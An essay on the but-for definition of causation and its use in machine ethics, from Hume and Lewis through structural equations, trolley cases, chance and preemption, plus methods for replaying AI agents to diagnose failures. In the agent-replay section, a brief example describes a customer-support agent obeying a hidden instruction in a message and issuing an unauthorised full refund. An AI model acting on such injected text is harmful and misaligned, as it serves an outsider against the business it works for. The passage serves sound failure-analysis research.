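# The Counterfactual Definition of Causation in Machine Ethics

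## The but-for definition and what machine ethics needs it for

Under the counterfactual definition of causation, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for test, as in "but for the dropped match, the barn would not have burned." In machine ethics, which tries to build moral reasoning into machines, this test is the simplest way for a program to work out what an action caused, and so which outcomes count for or against the action.

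*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes machine ethics as ethics for machines as subjects, in contrast to rules for people who use machines as objects. It also raises doubts about whether the notion is consistent, because weak versions require so little of a machine that "ethics" seems the wrong word, and strong versions may not apply to any existing machine. Some technical work avoids this problem by setting a more modest goal. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) want an "ethical supervisor", a component that checks an artificial agent's possible actions against moral rules. By "agent" they mean only a technical object that takes in information about its surroundings and acts to change them. The supervisor need not be a moral agent, but it needs some account of what each action causes.

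*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) describes an earlier system, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, that decides whether an agent may kill one person to save several but has no account of causation. Its rules for one scenario label the killing intentional, and its rules for another label it unintentional. So the programmer did the moral reasoning while writing the labels, and each new scenario needs a new program. Berreby and colleagues want the program to infer its verdict from general moral rules and an ethics-free description of the world, which requires it to trace causes. They start from the but-for definition: alpha caused beta if beta would not have happened without alpha. They call this definition naive because it fails when a backup cause would have produced the effect anyway, or when there are more causes than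 the effect needs. It is still the usual starting point. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) presents but-for causation as the key intuition behind its more elaborate definition.

### From Hume to Lewis

Berreby and colleagues trace the definition to the philosopher David Hume. In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection* (1748), Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where things similar to the first are always followed by things similar to the second. He then added, as if merely rephrasing, that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed."

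Hume's regularity and counterfactual formulations are different claims. Under the regularity formulation, whether this spark caused this fire depends on what happens after every similar spark. The counterfactual formulation concerns only this spark, this fire and what would have happened without the spark. When Hume mentions "both these definitions" a few lines later, he is contrasting regularity with a psychological definition, on which a cause is an object whose appearance brings the effect to mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) says it is hard to understand how Hume could have confused the regularity and counterfactual formulations, and notes that he never explored the counterfactual one.

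Later empiricists left it alone too, mainly because nobody had a good account of what makes a sentence about an unrealised possibility true. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis supplied one around 1970, and Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, used it to revive Hume's second sentence. The account relies on possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have gone. One world is closer to the actual world than another if it resembles the actual world more, all respects of similarity taken together. Write A □→ C for "if A were true, C would be true". Then:

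A □→ C is true if some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not.

A counterfactual is also trivially true if its antecedent, A, holds in no possible world. Adding detail to A can change whether the counterfactual is true. In *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, Collins gives the example of a match that would have lit if struck, but not if struck in the absence of oxygen.

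Lewis then defines causal dependence between two events c and e. Event e depends on c if both of these hold:

- if c occurred, e would occur;
- if c did not occur, e would not occur.

When c and e have both happened, the upper line is true, because the closest world where c occurs is the actual world, and e occurs there. Only the lower line then needs checking, and that check is the but-for test.

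The two events must also be distinct, which means that they are not identical, neither is part of the other and neither implies the other. You would not have written "Larry" without writing "rr", but writing "rr" did not cause you to write "Larry".

Lewis offers this as a definition of dependence, not of causation. He thinks dependence is enough for causation, but that an event can also have causes it does not depend on. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) proves a similar result for formal networks of arguments, where every but-for cause is also a cause under a Halpern–Pearl-style definition, but some causes under that definition fail the but-for test. A positive result from the test is therefore much safer to rely on than a negative one.

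### A plain case, and the ban on reasoning backwards

In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, Gretta cracks an egg at 8:00, puts it in the frying pan and eats it for breakfast. Cracking the egg and eating it are distinct events, and both happened. If Gretta had not cracked the egg, but everything before 8:00 had been the same and events had then run their ordinary course, the egg would not have reached the pan and she would not have eaten it. Cracking the egg was therefore a cause of her eating it. Most everyday cases are like this one in that they have no backup cause, such as another person ready to crack the egg if Gretta doesn't.

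Leaving everything before 8:00 unchanged prevents yesterday's shopping from depending on this morning's cooking. Otherwise, someone could reason that Gretta would only have failed to crack the egg if she had run out of eggs, so without the cracking she would not have gone shopping the day before. Philosophers call such reasoning backtracking, and Lewis rules it out. In his example, a barometer's reading depends on the air pressure, but the pressure does not depend on the reading. If the reading had been higher, the barometer would have been wrong.

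The ban on backtracking also prevents mistakes about common causes. Suppose falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and later brings a storm. If backtracking were allowed, we could reason that without the low reading the pressure would not have fallen, so there would have been no storm. The low reading would then count as a cause of the storm. A program that reasoned this way would also count a smoke alarm as a cause of the fire that set it off.

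Lewis objects that requiring causes to come before their effects would not help with the storm, since the reading does come first, and would rule out backward causation by stipulation. He prefers to derive the ban from closeness between worlds. A tiny violation of natural law just before 8:00 is enough to stop Gretta cracking the egg. Removing the cracking while keeping everything afterwards as it was would take many violations, to account for the egg in the pan, the shell in the bin and her memory of cracking it. Collins reports Elga's reply that statistical mechanics supplies cases where rejoining the actual course of events takes no greater violation than leaving it.

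That is a problem for Lewis's explanation of the ban, but much less of one for a programmer, who can build the ban in. In the causal models that Halpern and Pass discuss, changing one variable by hand affects only variables downstream of it. They think there is a case for sometimes allowing backtracking, partly because people backtrack when they judge causes, and their definition can accommodate it. But the ban seems the right default for judging an action, because what matters is the difference the action made in the circumstances the agent actually faced.

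### Particular causes and moral responsibility

"Smoking causes cancer" is a general causal claim, while "Her smoking caused her cancer" is a claim about an actual cause, also called a token cause. The general claim can be true even if the particular one is false, for example if her tumour came from asbestos. The but-for test is for particular cases. Sarmiento and colleagues choose actual causation for their supervisor because it also concerns particular events.

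The test also does not single out one cause as *the* cause. Lewis notes that people pick out causes that are abnormal, or under human control, or good or bad, and he declines to analyse how they choose. His account covers all of an event's causes, of which there are many. If Gretta could not have got an egg anywhere else, the farmer who sold it to her is a cause of her breakfast.

Being a cause is not the same as being morally responsible. The farmer who sells an egg to a poisoner may be a cause of a death and deserve no blame. It also seems possible to be responsible without being a cause. Berreby and colleagues mention someone who fails to rescue a drowning child, and whom we may hold responsible for a death they did not cause. Causation is still relevant, because the person could have prevented the death. Whether they caused it is also open to dispute. Lewis later extended dependence to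 absences, so that a gardener's failure to water the plants can cause them to die. By that standard, the failed rescuer is a cause too, along with everyone else who could have pulled the child out.

Some recent AI work defines responsibility counterfactually, in a way that is easy to confuse with the but-for test. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if the agent had a strategy guaranteed to prevent it, whatever the other agents did. In an example from one author, a car collided with a lorry behind it near a road junction. The lorry was so heavy that its driver could not have prevented the collision by braking or by not braking, so the driver is not responsible under this definition. A but-for test would compare what happened with what would have happened if the driver had acted differently, without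 requiring a strategy that guaranteed prevention.

### The trolley cases

Moral theories differ in what they need to know about causes, and the standard illustration is a pair of stories about a runaway vehicle. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track on to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander and added a second story. Berreby and colleagues call their versions "switch" and "push":

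- **Switch.** A train is heading for five workmen. The agent can divert it on to a side track, where it will kill one person.
- **Push.** There is no switch. The agent can push an onlooker off a bridge into the train's path. The train will kill the onlooker and stop, and the five will live.

The but-for test gives the same result for the agent's act in each story. Without the act, one person would have lived and five would have died.

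A consequentialist, who holds that whether an act is right depends only on the value of its consequences, needs little from a theory of causation beyond a complete list of the outcomes of each available act, including doing nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, traditional consequentialism counts as a consequence anything for which the act is a causally necessary condition, which is more or less the but-for test. Berreby and colleagues report that people tend to accept switching and reject pushing, though the two are equally right if only the number of deaths matters.

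The doctrine of double effect is one attempt to explain the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that one may kill an attacker in self-defence provided one does not intend the death. In the version that Berreby and colleagues program, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

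1. *Nature of the act.* The act in itself is good or morally indifferent.
2. *Means-end.* The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
3. *Right intention.* The agent intends only the good effect, and the bad one is at most a side effect.
4. *Proportionality.* The good effect is at least as weighty as the bad.

Checking proportionality requires the same list of outcomes that a consequentialist needs, but checking the means-end condition requires knowing how one effect causes another. In the push case, the five survive because the train hits the onlooker. In the switch case, they survive because the train has left their track, and they would survive even if the side track were empty. Timestamps can't establish whether an effect is a means, because the New Catholic Encyclopedia states the doctrine of double effect in terms of the order of causality and "not necessarily" the order of time.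 Formal tests for means also have problems.

The right-intention condition is about the agent's mind, but Foot's account of intention ties it to causation because it holds that a person intends both their ends and the means to those ends. Berreby and colleagues therefore merge this condition with the means-end condition, treating intending an event as equivalent to using it as a means.

The condition on the nature of the act requires a boundary between an act and its effects. Berreby and colleagues treat pushing, considered alone, as morally indifferent, so it passes this condition and fails a later one. Thomson would disagree, because she argues that shoving someone infringes one of their rights even if no harm results. If she is right, pushing may fail this condition regardless of its effects.

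Foot herself rejected double effect as the solution. On her view the tram driver faces two negative duties, not to injure five and not to injure one, and should do the lesser injury. Someone who kills an innocent person to save others breaks a negative duty in order to fulfil a positive duty to bring aid, which is generally weaker. Thomson's bystander makes trouble for this view. If he throws the switch he kills one, and if he stands still he kills nobody and merely lets five die, yet in 1985 Thomson thought he may throw it. (She later changed her mind.)

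This argument depends on a distinction between causing deaths and allowing them, which the but-for test does not provide. The five would have lived if the bystander had thrown the switch, so if omissions can be causes, his inaction caused their deaths. Thomson takes it as obvious that it did not, but Sarmiento and colleagues write that inaction would cause the deaths in the same sort of case. Anyone who programs the trolley problem has to decide whether to count inaction as a cause.

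### Choosing an act and judging it afterwards

The but-for test, as usually stated, applies to events that have already happened. Someone judging a past act knows what followed it and has to work out only what would have happened otherwise. An agent still deciding has to predict both what would follow if it acted and what would follow if it did not, because neither of Lewis's two counterfactuals is automatically true yet. Sarmiento and colleagues make this manageable by assuming a deterministic world that moves in discrete steps.

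Without that assumption, the two tasks can lead to different verdicts. The encyclopedia's article on consequentialism describes Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. If Alice had not bought the ticket, the teenager would not have been on the bus, so buying it was a cause of the death. Consequentialists who judge acts by their actual consequences call the purchase wrong but blameless, while those who judge by what Alice could have foreseen say it was not wrong.

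The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that most consequentialists offer their theory as a standard of rightness, not as a procedure to follow before acting, much as the laws of physics govern a golf ball's flight without the golfer having to calculate it. A person can decide by habit and intuition, but the designer of an ethical supervisor has to supply a procedure. That procedure will have to work from forecasts, because a machine in Alice's place could not have known about the crash any more than she could.

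## Describing the case and working out what would have happened instead

Anyone who applies the but-for test must first describe the case by deciding which events to include, what each event directly affects, and what the agent could have done instead. These decisions can determine the test's result in advance.

Sarmiento and colleagues criticise two shortcuts in programs that model the trolley problem. One is to write the deaths into the definitions of the acts, so that pulling the lever "kills one" and doing nothing "kills five". The program then needs no account of causation, but it treats pulling a lever much like shooting someone. Both options count as bad in themselves, and so fail the first condition of double effect, purely because of how the programmer described them.

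The other shortcut is to compare the end of the story with the start and attribute every change to the agent. Suppose a hitman shoots one of the five workmen just before the agent diverts the train. Two people who were alive at the start are dead at the end, so the agent counts as having caused both deaths. Such mistakes are unavoidable when several agents can act at the same time, as they usually can outside thought experiments.

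Sarmiento and colleagues would instead give the lever a direct effect only on the train's movement and have the program work out who dies. That requires a notation for how one thing leads to another, and machine ethics mostly uses structural equations or action languages.

### Structural equations

A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each. Here is one for the trolley case with the hitman, where 1 means yes and 0 means no:

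| Variable | Meaning | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| L | The agent pulls the lever | L = 1 |
| H | The hitman shoots a workman | H = 1 |
| S | The train takes the side track | S = L |
| P | The person on the side track dies | P = S |
| W | The hitman's target dies | W = max(H, 1 − S) |
| F | The other four workmen die | F = 1 − S |

The equation for W means the target dies if the hitman shoots him or the train stays on the main track. When L and H are both 1, the person on the side track and the hitman's target die, and the other four live.

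To find out what would have happened if the agent had not pulled the lever, we replace L = 1 with L = 0, leave the other equations alone and calculate again. P changes from 1 to 0, so pulling the lever caused the death on the side track. W stays at 1, so pulling the lever did not cause the target's death. If we go back to the original model and replace H = 1 with H = 0, W changes to 0, so the shot caused the target's death. The model therefore gives the correct result for this case, unlike the comparison of start and end.

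Replacing an equation in this way is an intervention. We can also intervene on variables in the middle of a model. Suppose the agent pulls the lever but the points jam, so the train stays on the main track. We replace S = L with S = 0, and L remains at 1, because each equation sets the variable on its left and has no effect on those on its right. This enforces the ban on backtracking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens an intervention to the small miracle in Lewis's account.

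Suppose X and Y actually have the values x and y. Then Y counterfactually depends on X if, for some value x′ other than x, replacing X's equation with X = x′ gives Y a value other than y.

Some philosophers read each equation as a set of counterfactuals, while Judea Pearl, who gave the framework its modern form, takes the equations to represent basic mechanisms. On either reading, the modeller has to know how levers and trains work before writing the equations. This is a problem for a philosopher who hopes to define causation in terms of something else, but less of one for a programmer, who only wants to use general knowledge to reach a verdict about one event.

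There is no uniquely correct set of variables. We could add the cables and points that connect the lever to the track without changing the verdicts. Leaving out the hitman would be a mistake, because the model would then imply that his target survived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several proposed requirements for a good model. Adding more variables should not overturn its verdicts, its variables should not represent logically related events, and it should not include possibilities that nobody takes seriously. For example, if a model includes the possibility of the Queen watering your flowers, her failure to do so becomes a cause of their death. These requirements rule out some bad models but leave a lot to the modeller's judgement.

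### Action languages

Structural equations have no built-in notion of time. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, say it is unclear how such models could represent the order of events, or conditions that hold only for a while. Action languages, which come from research on automated planning, are designed to represent both.

In the language Sarmiento and colleagues use, a state specifies whether each fact that can change is true. An event has preconditions, which must hold for it to happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Facts stay as they are until an event changes them. Some events are actions, which also need an agent to decide on them. Others happen automatically as soon as their triggering conditions hold.

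Their running example is a village that gets its drinking water from a river, which flows from a lake. One factory near the lake makes internet-connected speakers and another makes life-saving medicines:

| Event | Conditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker production (action) | None | Jobs; speaker wastewater |
| Medicine production (action) | None | Doses of medicine; medicine wastewater |
| Discharge into the lake (automatic) | Speaker wastewater, or medicine wastewater while its treatment plant is out of service | Pollution above the threshold |
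| Failure of the drinking-water plant (automatic) | Pollution above the threshold | Villagers have no drinking water |

Suppose that only the medicine factory starts production, while its treatment plant is out of service. Production creates wastewater at the first step, the wastewater enters the lake at the second, and the drinking-water plant fails at the third. To apply the but-for test, we remove production from the list of actions and work through the steps again. Without production there is no wastewater, and the villagers keep their water, so production caused the harm. The fault at the treatment plant was also a cause, because the lake would have stayed clean if the plant had been working.

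The direct effects of making medicines are medicine and wastewater. The loss of drinking water is not part of the act, so a program can weigh the medicine against the lost drinking water without treating production as bad in itself.

The language also separates the effects an event normally has from the effects it has on a particular occasion. If someone flips a switch to turn on a light that is already on, the record includes the flip but doesn't count the light being on as one of its actual effects. Without this distinction, an agent could get credit or blame for a change that had already happened.

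Deleting an action can make later actions impossible. In *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026) describe a nuclear power plant whose cooling system can fail only if it is working and can be fixed only if it has failed. In one history, the system fails, engineers fix it, and it fails again. If we delete the first failure, the engineers have nothing to fix, so the rest of the history cannot happen as written. The programmer has to decide whether to delete the repair too.

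Their full model also covers continuous change. The core's temperature starts at −50 degrees and rises by 35 degrees a second if a pipe has ruptured, by 55 if the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have happened. If both happen at the start, the core reaches 950 degrees after ten seconds. Without the rupture, it would have reached 500. So the rupture is a but-for cause of the core being above 900 degrees at that moment, but not of it being above 400.

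### What the agent does instead

In the trolley model L has only two values, so there is only one way for the agent not to pull the lever. Most acts have more than one alternative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake from a shop, eats it and falls ill, because she is allergic to coconut. Whether the theft caused her illness depends on what we imagine in its place:

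| What Suzy does instead | Is she ill? | Did the theft cause her illness? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves with nothing | No | Yes |
| Buys the coconut cake | Yes | No |
| Steals a Bath bun | No | Yes |

Lewis later held that we should imagine the act "completely and cleanly excised from history", with nothing resembling it left behind. On this view, Suzy would have left with nothing, so the theft caused her illness.

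Another approach is to ask what she would have done if she had not stolen the cake, which is presumably whatever she considered the next best option. If she had enough money, she might have bought the same cake, in which case the theft made no difference to her health. If she could only afford a Bath bun, the theft caused her illness. It seems odd for the answer to depend on how much money she had.

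A third approach is to name the alternative. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer treats causation as a relation between four things, in which one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. Stealing the cake rather than leaving with nothing caused Suzy to be ill rather than well, but stealing it rather than buying it did not. Both statements are true because they compare the theft with different alternatives.

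Some philosophers see no need for this. They would say that the theft was a cause of Suzy's illness, but that mentioning it is unhelpful when a doctor asks why she is ill. It would be a good answer in a conversation about the consequences of her shoplifting.

A modeller who doesn't name the alternative still chooses one by deciding which values a variable can take. If Suzy's variable includes all four options, her illness depends on the theft, because the definition above requires only that some other value would make a difference. Her illness does not depend on the theft if the only values are "steals the cake" and "buys the cake".

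Naming the alternative seems the best of these approaches for judging machines. Doing nothing is a strange baseline for a machine whose job is to act, such as a car in moving traffic. Asking what the agent would otherwise have done can excuse a harmful act because the agent's second choice was also bad. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist can't defend himself by saying he would otherwise have mounted the pavement and hit her there. It makes more sense to compare what he did with stopping at the light. An agent that is still deciding already has a list of available acts and can compare them with one another.

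### When the outcome is a matter of chance

So far, each alternative has had one definite outcome. Lewis thought a theory of causation should also cover events that are partly a matter of chance. In a version of one of his examples, someone connects a bomb to a Geiger counter near a radioactive source, so that it explodes if the counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes. You turn a dial that lowers the number of clicks needed, and the bomb explodes. You seem to have helped cause the explosion. But if you had left the dial alone, an explosion would have been very unlikely but still possible, so it is not true that the bomb would not have exploded.

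Lewis therefore revised his definition of dependence. For two distinct events c and e that both happened:

e depends on c if, had c not occurred, the chance of e would have been much less than it actually was.

The earlier definition is the special case where the chance falls from 1 to 0.

Raising the chance of an outcome is not the same as causing it, though. Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient who is very likely to have a heart attack, and the operation brings one on even though it lowered the overall risk. The operation caused an outcome that it made less likely. A stone thrown at a bottle makes the bottle more likely to break, but it doesn't cause the break if another stone gets there first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Lewis could perhaps handle the surgery case by finding an intermediate event that the operation made more likely and that in turn made the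 heart attack more likely, but he never solved the problem of the stones.

Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, deals with chance without using probabilities, by allowing an equation to have several possible results. In his example, a patient will certainly die without treatment and may or may not recover with it. Let X be 1 if the patient receives treatment and Y be 1 if the patient recovers:

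- if X = 0, then Y = 0;
- if X = 1, then Y is either 0 or 1.

Suppose the patient receives no treatment and dies. An ordinary causal model would need a hidden variable that fixes whether the treatment would have worked. In Beckers's model, no fact determines this, so the patient might or might not have recovered with treatment.

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) weakens counterfactual dependence to match. An outcome now depends on an act if the outcome *might* have been different without it, so the patient's death depends on the lack of treatment. (Beckers's definition of a cause builds on this relation but is more complicated.)

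This weaker test is easy to pass. In another of Beckers's examples, a patient can have either of two treatments that sometimes work. The patient has the usual one and doesn't recover. The other might have worked, so by this test the failure to recover depends on the choice of treatment. If both treatments work equally often, there is no dependence by Lewis's definition, because the other treatment would have left the patient's chances the same. Lewis's definition seems the better guide to whether the doctor did anything wrong, but it requires the probabilities, which may not be available.

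Beckers also holds the actual result of a chance event fixed, unless the intervention changes the conditions that produced it. So if you bet on tails and the coin landed heads, you would have won by betting on heads. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) warns against relying on such counterfactuals when making policy. In its example, which involves Switzerland and Luxembourg, a coin lands heads and thereby prevents a suicidal declaration of war. Holding that result fixed makes tossing coins look like a good way to manage relations between the two countries. Beckers himself insists that a counterfactual about one toss is different from a prediction about the next, so the objection is to a misuse of his counterfactuals. They are suitable for judging a past act, but an agent that is still deciding needs to consider every result the coin might have.

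Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv do this by dividing each action into a part the agent chooses and a reaction the environment determines. For example, a robot may choose to move to a risky location, and the environment then determines whether the robot becomes vulnerable to interference. An action *certainly causes* an outcome if it is a cause in every way events could unfold, and *possibly causes* it if it is a cause in at least one. Checking every possibility quickly becomes impractical, since ten actions with two possible reactions each already produce 1,024 histories. They therefore develop a method of reasoning backwards from the outcome to the starting conditions.

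### Rerunning an AI agent

Nobody can write usable equations for how a large language model chooses what to do, but developers can sometimes run the model again. An AI agent built on such a model works through a task step by step, calling tools such as a database or a payment system, and a log records each step. When something goes wrong, a person or another model often reads the log and names the step at fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that reading a log cannot show whether a step caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They want developers to restore the agent and its surroundings to an earlier point, change one thing in the history the agent sees, and let it continue.

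*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats the log as a causal model. At each step the agent has certain information, the language model draws an action at random from those it might take, and a tool returns a result. A developer intervenes on one step and lets the agent continue from there many times. The outcomes vary because the model's choices are partly random, so the developer measures how often the bad one occurs.

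In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Shah identifies the decision as the cause and considers it a mistake to blame the step that issued the refund. Under the but-for test, both steps are causes, because there would have been no refund if either step had been missing. But a developer who wants to prevent the next such refund needs to know about the decision.

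One of Shah's interventions forces the agent to take a particular action, which amounts to specifying the alternative. Another, called resampling, has the agent choose again with the same information. Resampling is closer to working out what the agent would otherwise have done, but the agent may choose the same action again.

Resampling one step also means resampling every step after it. Suppose an agent greets a customer, looks up an order and then makes a decision that goes wrong half the time. If we resample the greeting, the agent also makes the decision again, so about half of the reruns turn out well and the greeting appears to matter. To solve this, Shah looks for the *latest* step at which resampling still makes a statistically clear difference. This rule found the right step in a small artificial model in which Shah had set the answer in advance. Shah has not applied it to tools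 with real side effects, which are harder to rerun because, for example, rerunning a step does not reverse a refund that the agent has already paid.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use named alternatives and add a control. They restore a simulated environment to its state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with another, and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action, which they call a placebo. Their measure of the replacement's effect is:

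causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the replacement and in one of five after the original action, the causal repair is 60 percentage points.

We repeat the original action as a placebo, even though we already know how it turned out, because the agent may be luckier the second time. Without the placebo, we would attribute the effects of that luck to the replacement.

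These comparisons measure how much a different action would change the agent's prospects from a given point, which is close to what Lewis's chance-raising definition requires. They do not show what would have happened in the original run with the same luck. To show that, the developer must also reproduce the luck, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp found is easy to get wrong. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. They then restored identical copies of each state, restarting the random-number generator from the original run's seed. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

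The original run had already used some of its random numbers when it was saved, and the saved state did not record how many. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the random number generator's position, all 24 states matched the original run. They would have missed the problem if they had compared the copies only with one another or compared final scores, which were the same throughout.

Exact repetition may not be possible with commercial models. Shah notes that their output varies even on the least random setting, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. A model running alone on the developer's own computer with a fixed seed can produce exactly the same output each time.

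Developers also have to be careful about what they change. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake and later fails at its task. If developers remove the deletion from the history the agent reads but leave the file deleted, they learn only how reading about the deletion affected the agent. To find out what would have happened without the deletion, they have to restore the file as well.

### When nobody can show what would have happened

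Someone injured by an AI product is unlikely to be able to do any of this, since the manufacturer usually has the logs and the model. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, makes causation easier to prove. Under Article 10, a court presumes that a defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The court also presumes a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but would face excessive difficulty in proving it, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The National Law Review quotes the draft's reasoning that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person".

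HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* points out that the presumptions are rebuttable, so a manufacturer can still win by showing that the defect did not cause the damage. The directive determines who loses if nobody can show what would have happened without the defect, but it leaves that question itself open.

According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive where things stand with member state transposition*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market from that date. As of 5 December 2026, that is four days away. Products placed on the market earlier remain under the 1985 directive.

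## When a backup or a second sufficient cause defeats the test

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when something else would have brought about the outcome anyway. Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, calls this redundant causation. It includes preemption, where one cause produces the outcome and cuts off a backup, and symmetric overdetermination, where two causes that would each have been enough produce the outcome together. Sarmiento and colleagues mention pollution, suicide and economic loss as examples from outside philosophy, and complain that most work in computational ethics avoids such cases.

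### Running the test on three patterns

Two assassins, A and B, have agreed that one of them will shoot a dictator. Both take aim. A shoots and kills him, while B sees her shoot and holds his fire. This example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a case of *early preemption* because A's shot stops B's attempt before the dictator dies.

If A had not taken aim, B would have fired and the dictator would still have died, so A's taking aim fails the but-for test. If B had not taken aim, A would still have killed him, so B's taking aim fails too. By this test, neither assassin caused the death.

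In *late preemption*, the backup is still on its way when the outcome happens. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Here are the equations, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| Variable | Equation | What happened | Without Suzy's throw | Without Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST: Suzy throws | Set by hand | 1 | 0 | 1 |
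| BT: Billy throws | Set by hand | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SH: Suzy's rock hits | SH = ST | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BH: Billy's rock hits | BH = BT and not SH | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BS: the bottle shatters | BS = SH or BH | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row never changes, so neither throw is a cause under the test.

The village that gets its drinking water from a lake also provides an example of symmetric overdetermination. The medicine factory's treatment plant has been out of order since the beginning of the month, so either factory's wastewater alone is enough to disable the drinking-water plant. Sarmiento and colleagues describe two versions. In the sequential version, the speaker factory starts production a few hours before the medicine factory. In the simultaneous version, they start together. In both versions, pollution reaches twice the threshold and the villagers have no water.

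Only the simultaneous version is symmetric. In the sequential one, the speaker factory's wastewater does the damage before the medicine factory's arrives, so it is a case of preemption. But the same equation covers both:

N = S or (M and T)

N means that the villagers have no water, S that the speaker factory operates, M that the medicine factory operates, and T that the treatment plant is out of order. All four variables are 1. If we change only S or only M to 0, N stays at 1 because of the other factory, so each owner can truthfully say that the villagers would have lost their water anyway. Even the fault at the treatment plant, which was a cause when the medicine factory operated alone, no longer passes the test.

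| Act | What happens without it | But-for test | Usual judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes aim | B shoots the dictator | Not a cause | Cause |
| B takes aim | A shoots the dictator | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Suzy throws | Billy's rock breaks the bottle | Not a cause | Cause |
| Billy throws | Suzy's rock breaks the bottle | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Speaker factory starts first | Medicine wastewater stops the water supply | Not a cause | Cause |
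| Medicine factory starts later | Speaker wastewater stops the water supply | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Speaker factory starts at the same time | Medicine wastewater stops the water supply | Not a cause | Cause |
| Medicine factory starts at the same time | Speaker wastewater stops the water supply | Not a cause | Cause |

The test is right about B, Billy and the late-starting medicine factory, but only because nobody passes it.

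The judgements about the factories come from Sarmiento and colleagues and match those of the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions. Lewis is less sure about simultaneous cases. He thinks it may be unclear whether to call both candidates causes or neither, though we certainly can't pick just one, so he sets these cases aside as poor tests of a theory. An ethical supervisor in charge of a factory can't set them aside, because it needs a verdict on what caused the villagers to lose their water.

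Lewis also notes that we can call the two acts together a cause. If neither factory had operated, the villagers would have had water, so the acts pass the test as a pair. But the assassins also pass as a pair, and so do Suzy and Billy. Testing pairs shows that somebody in the group caused the outcome, but it doesn't distinguish A, who shot a man, from B, who never fired.

### Lewis's chains of dependence

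Lewis already had an answer to early preemption in 1973. He defined causation by chains of dependence, much as we can define an ancestor by a chain of parents:

- A causal chain is a finite sequence of actual events, each of which depends on the one before it.
- c is a cause of e if and only if a causal chain leads from c to e.

To find a chain from A to the dictator's death, we need an event in between. The encyclopedia suggests A's bullet in mid-air:

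| Variable | Equation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| TA: A takes aim | Set by hand | 1 |
| TB: B takes aim | Set by hand | 1 |
| FA: A fires | FA = TA | 1 |
| FB: B fires | FB = TB and not FA | 0 |
| U: A's bullet is in mid-air | U = FA | 1 |
| D: the dictator dies | D = U or FB | 1 |

If A had not taken aim, her bullet would not have been in the air, so U depends on TA. To represent the bullet vanishing on the way, we set U to 0 and leave the other equations alone. A has still fired and B has still held back, so D changes to 0. The death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on A's taking aim, so A's taking aim is a cause. No chain starts from B, because changing TB to 0 changes nothing else.

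This argument depends on the ban on backtracking. Without it, we could reason that if the bullet had been missing, A would not have fired, so B would have fired instead.

Berreby and colleagues reject the but-for definition because of another story about Suzy and Billy, in which Billy stands by with a rock and throws it only if Suzy doesn't. They think Suzy is surely responsible for the broken bottle whatever Billy would have done. The story is a good objection to the plain test, but it is another case of early preemption, which Lewis's chains can handle. As Collins explains, the shattering depends on Suzy's rock being in mid-flight, which in turn depends on her throw.

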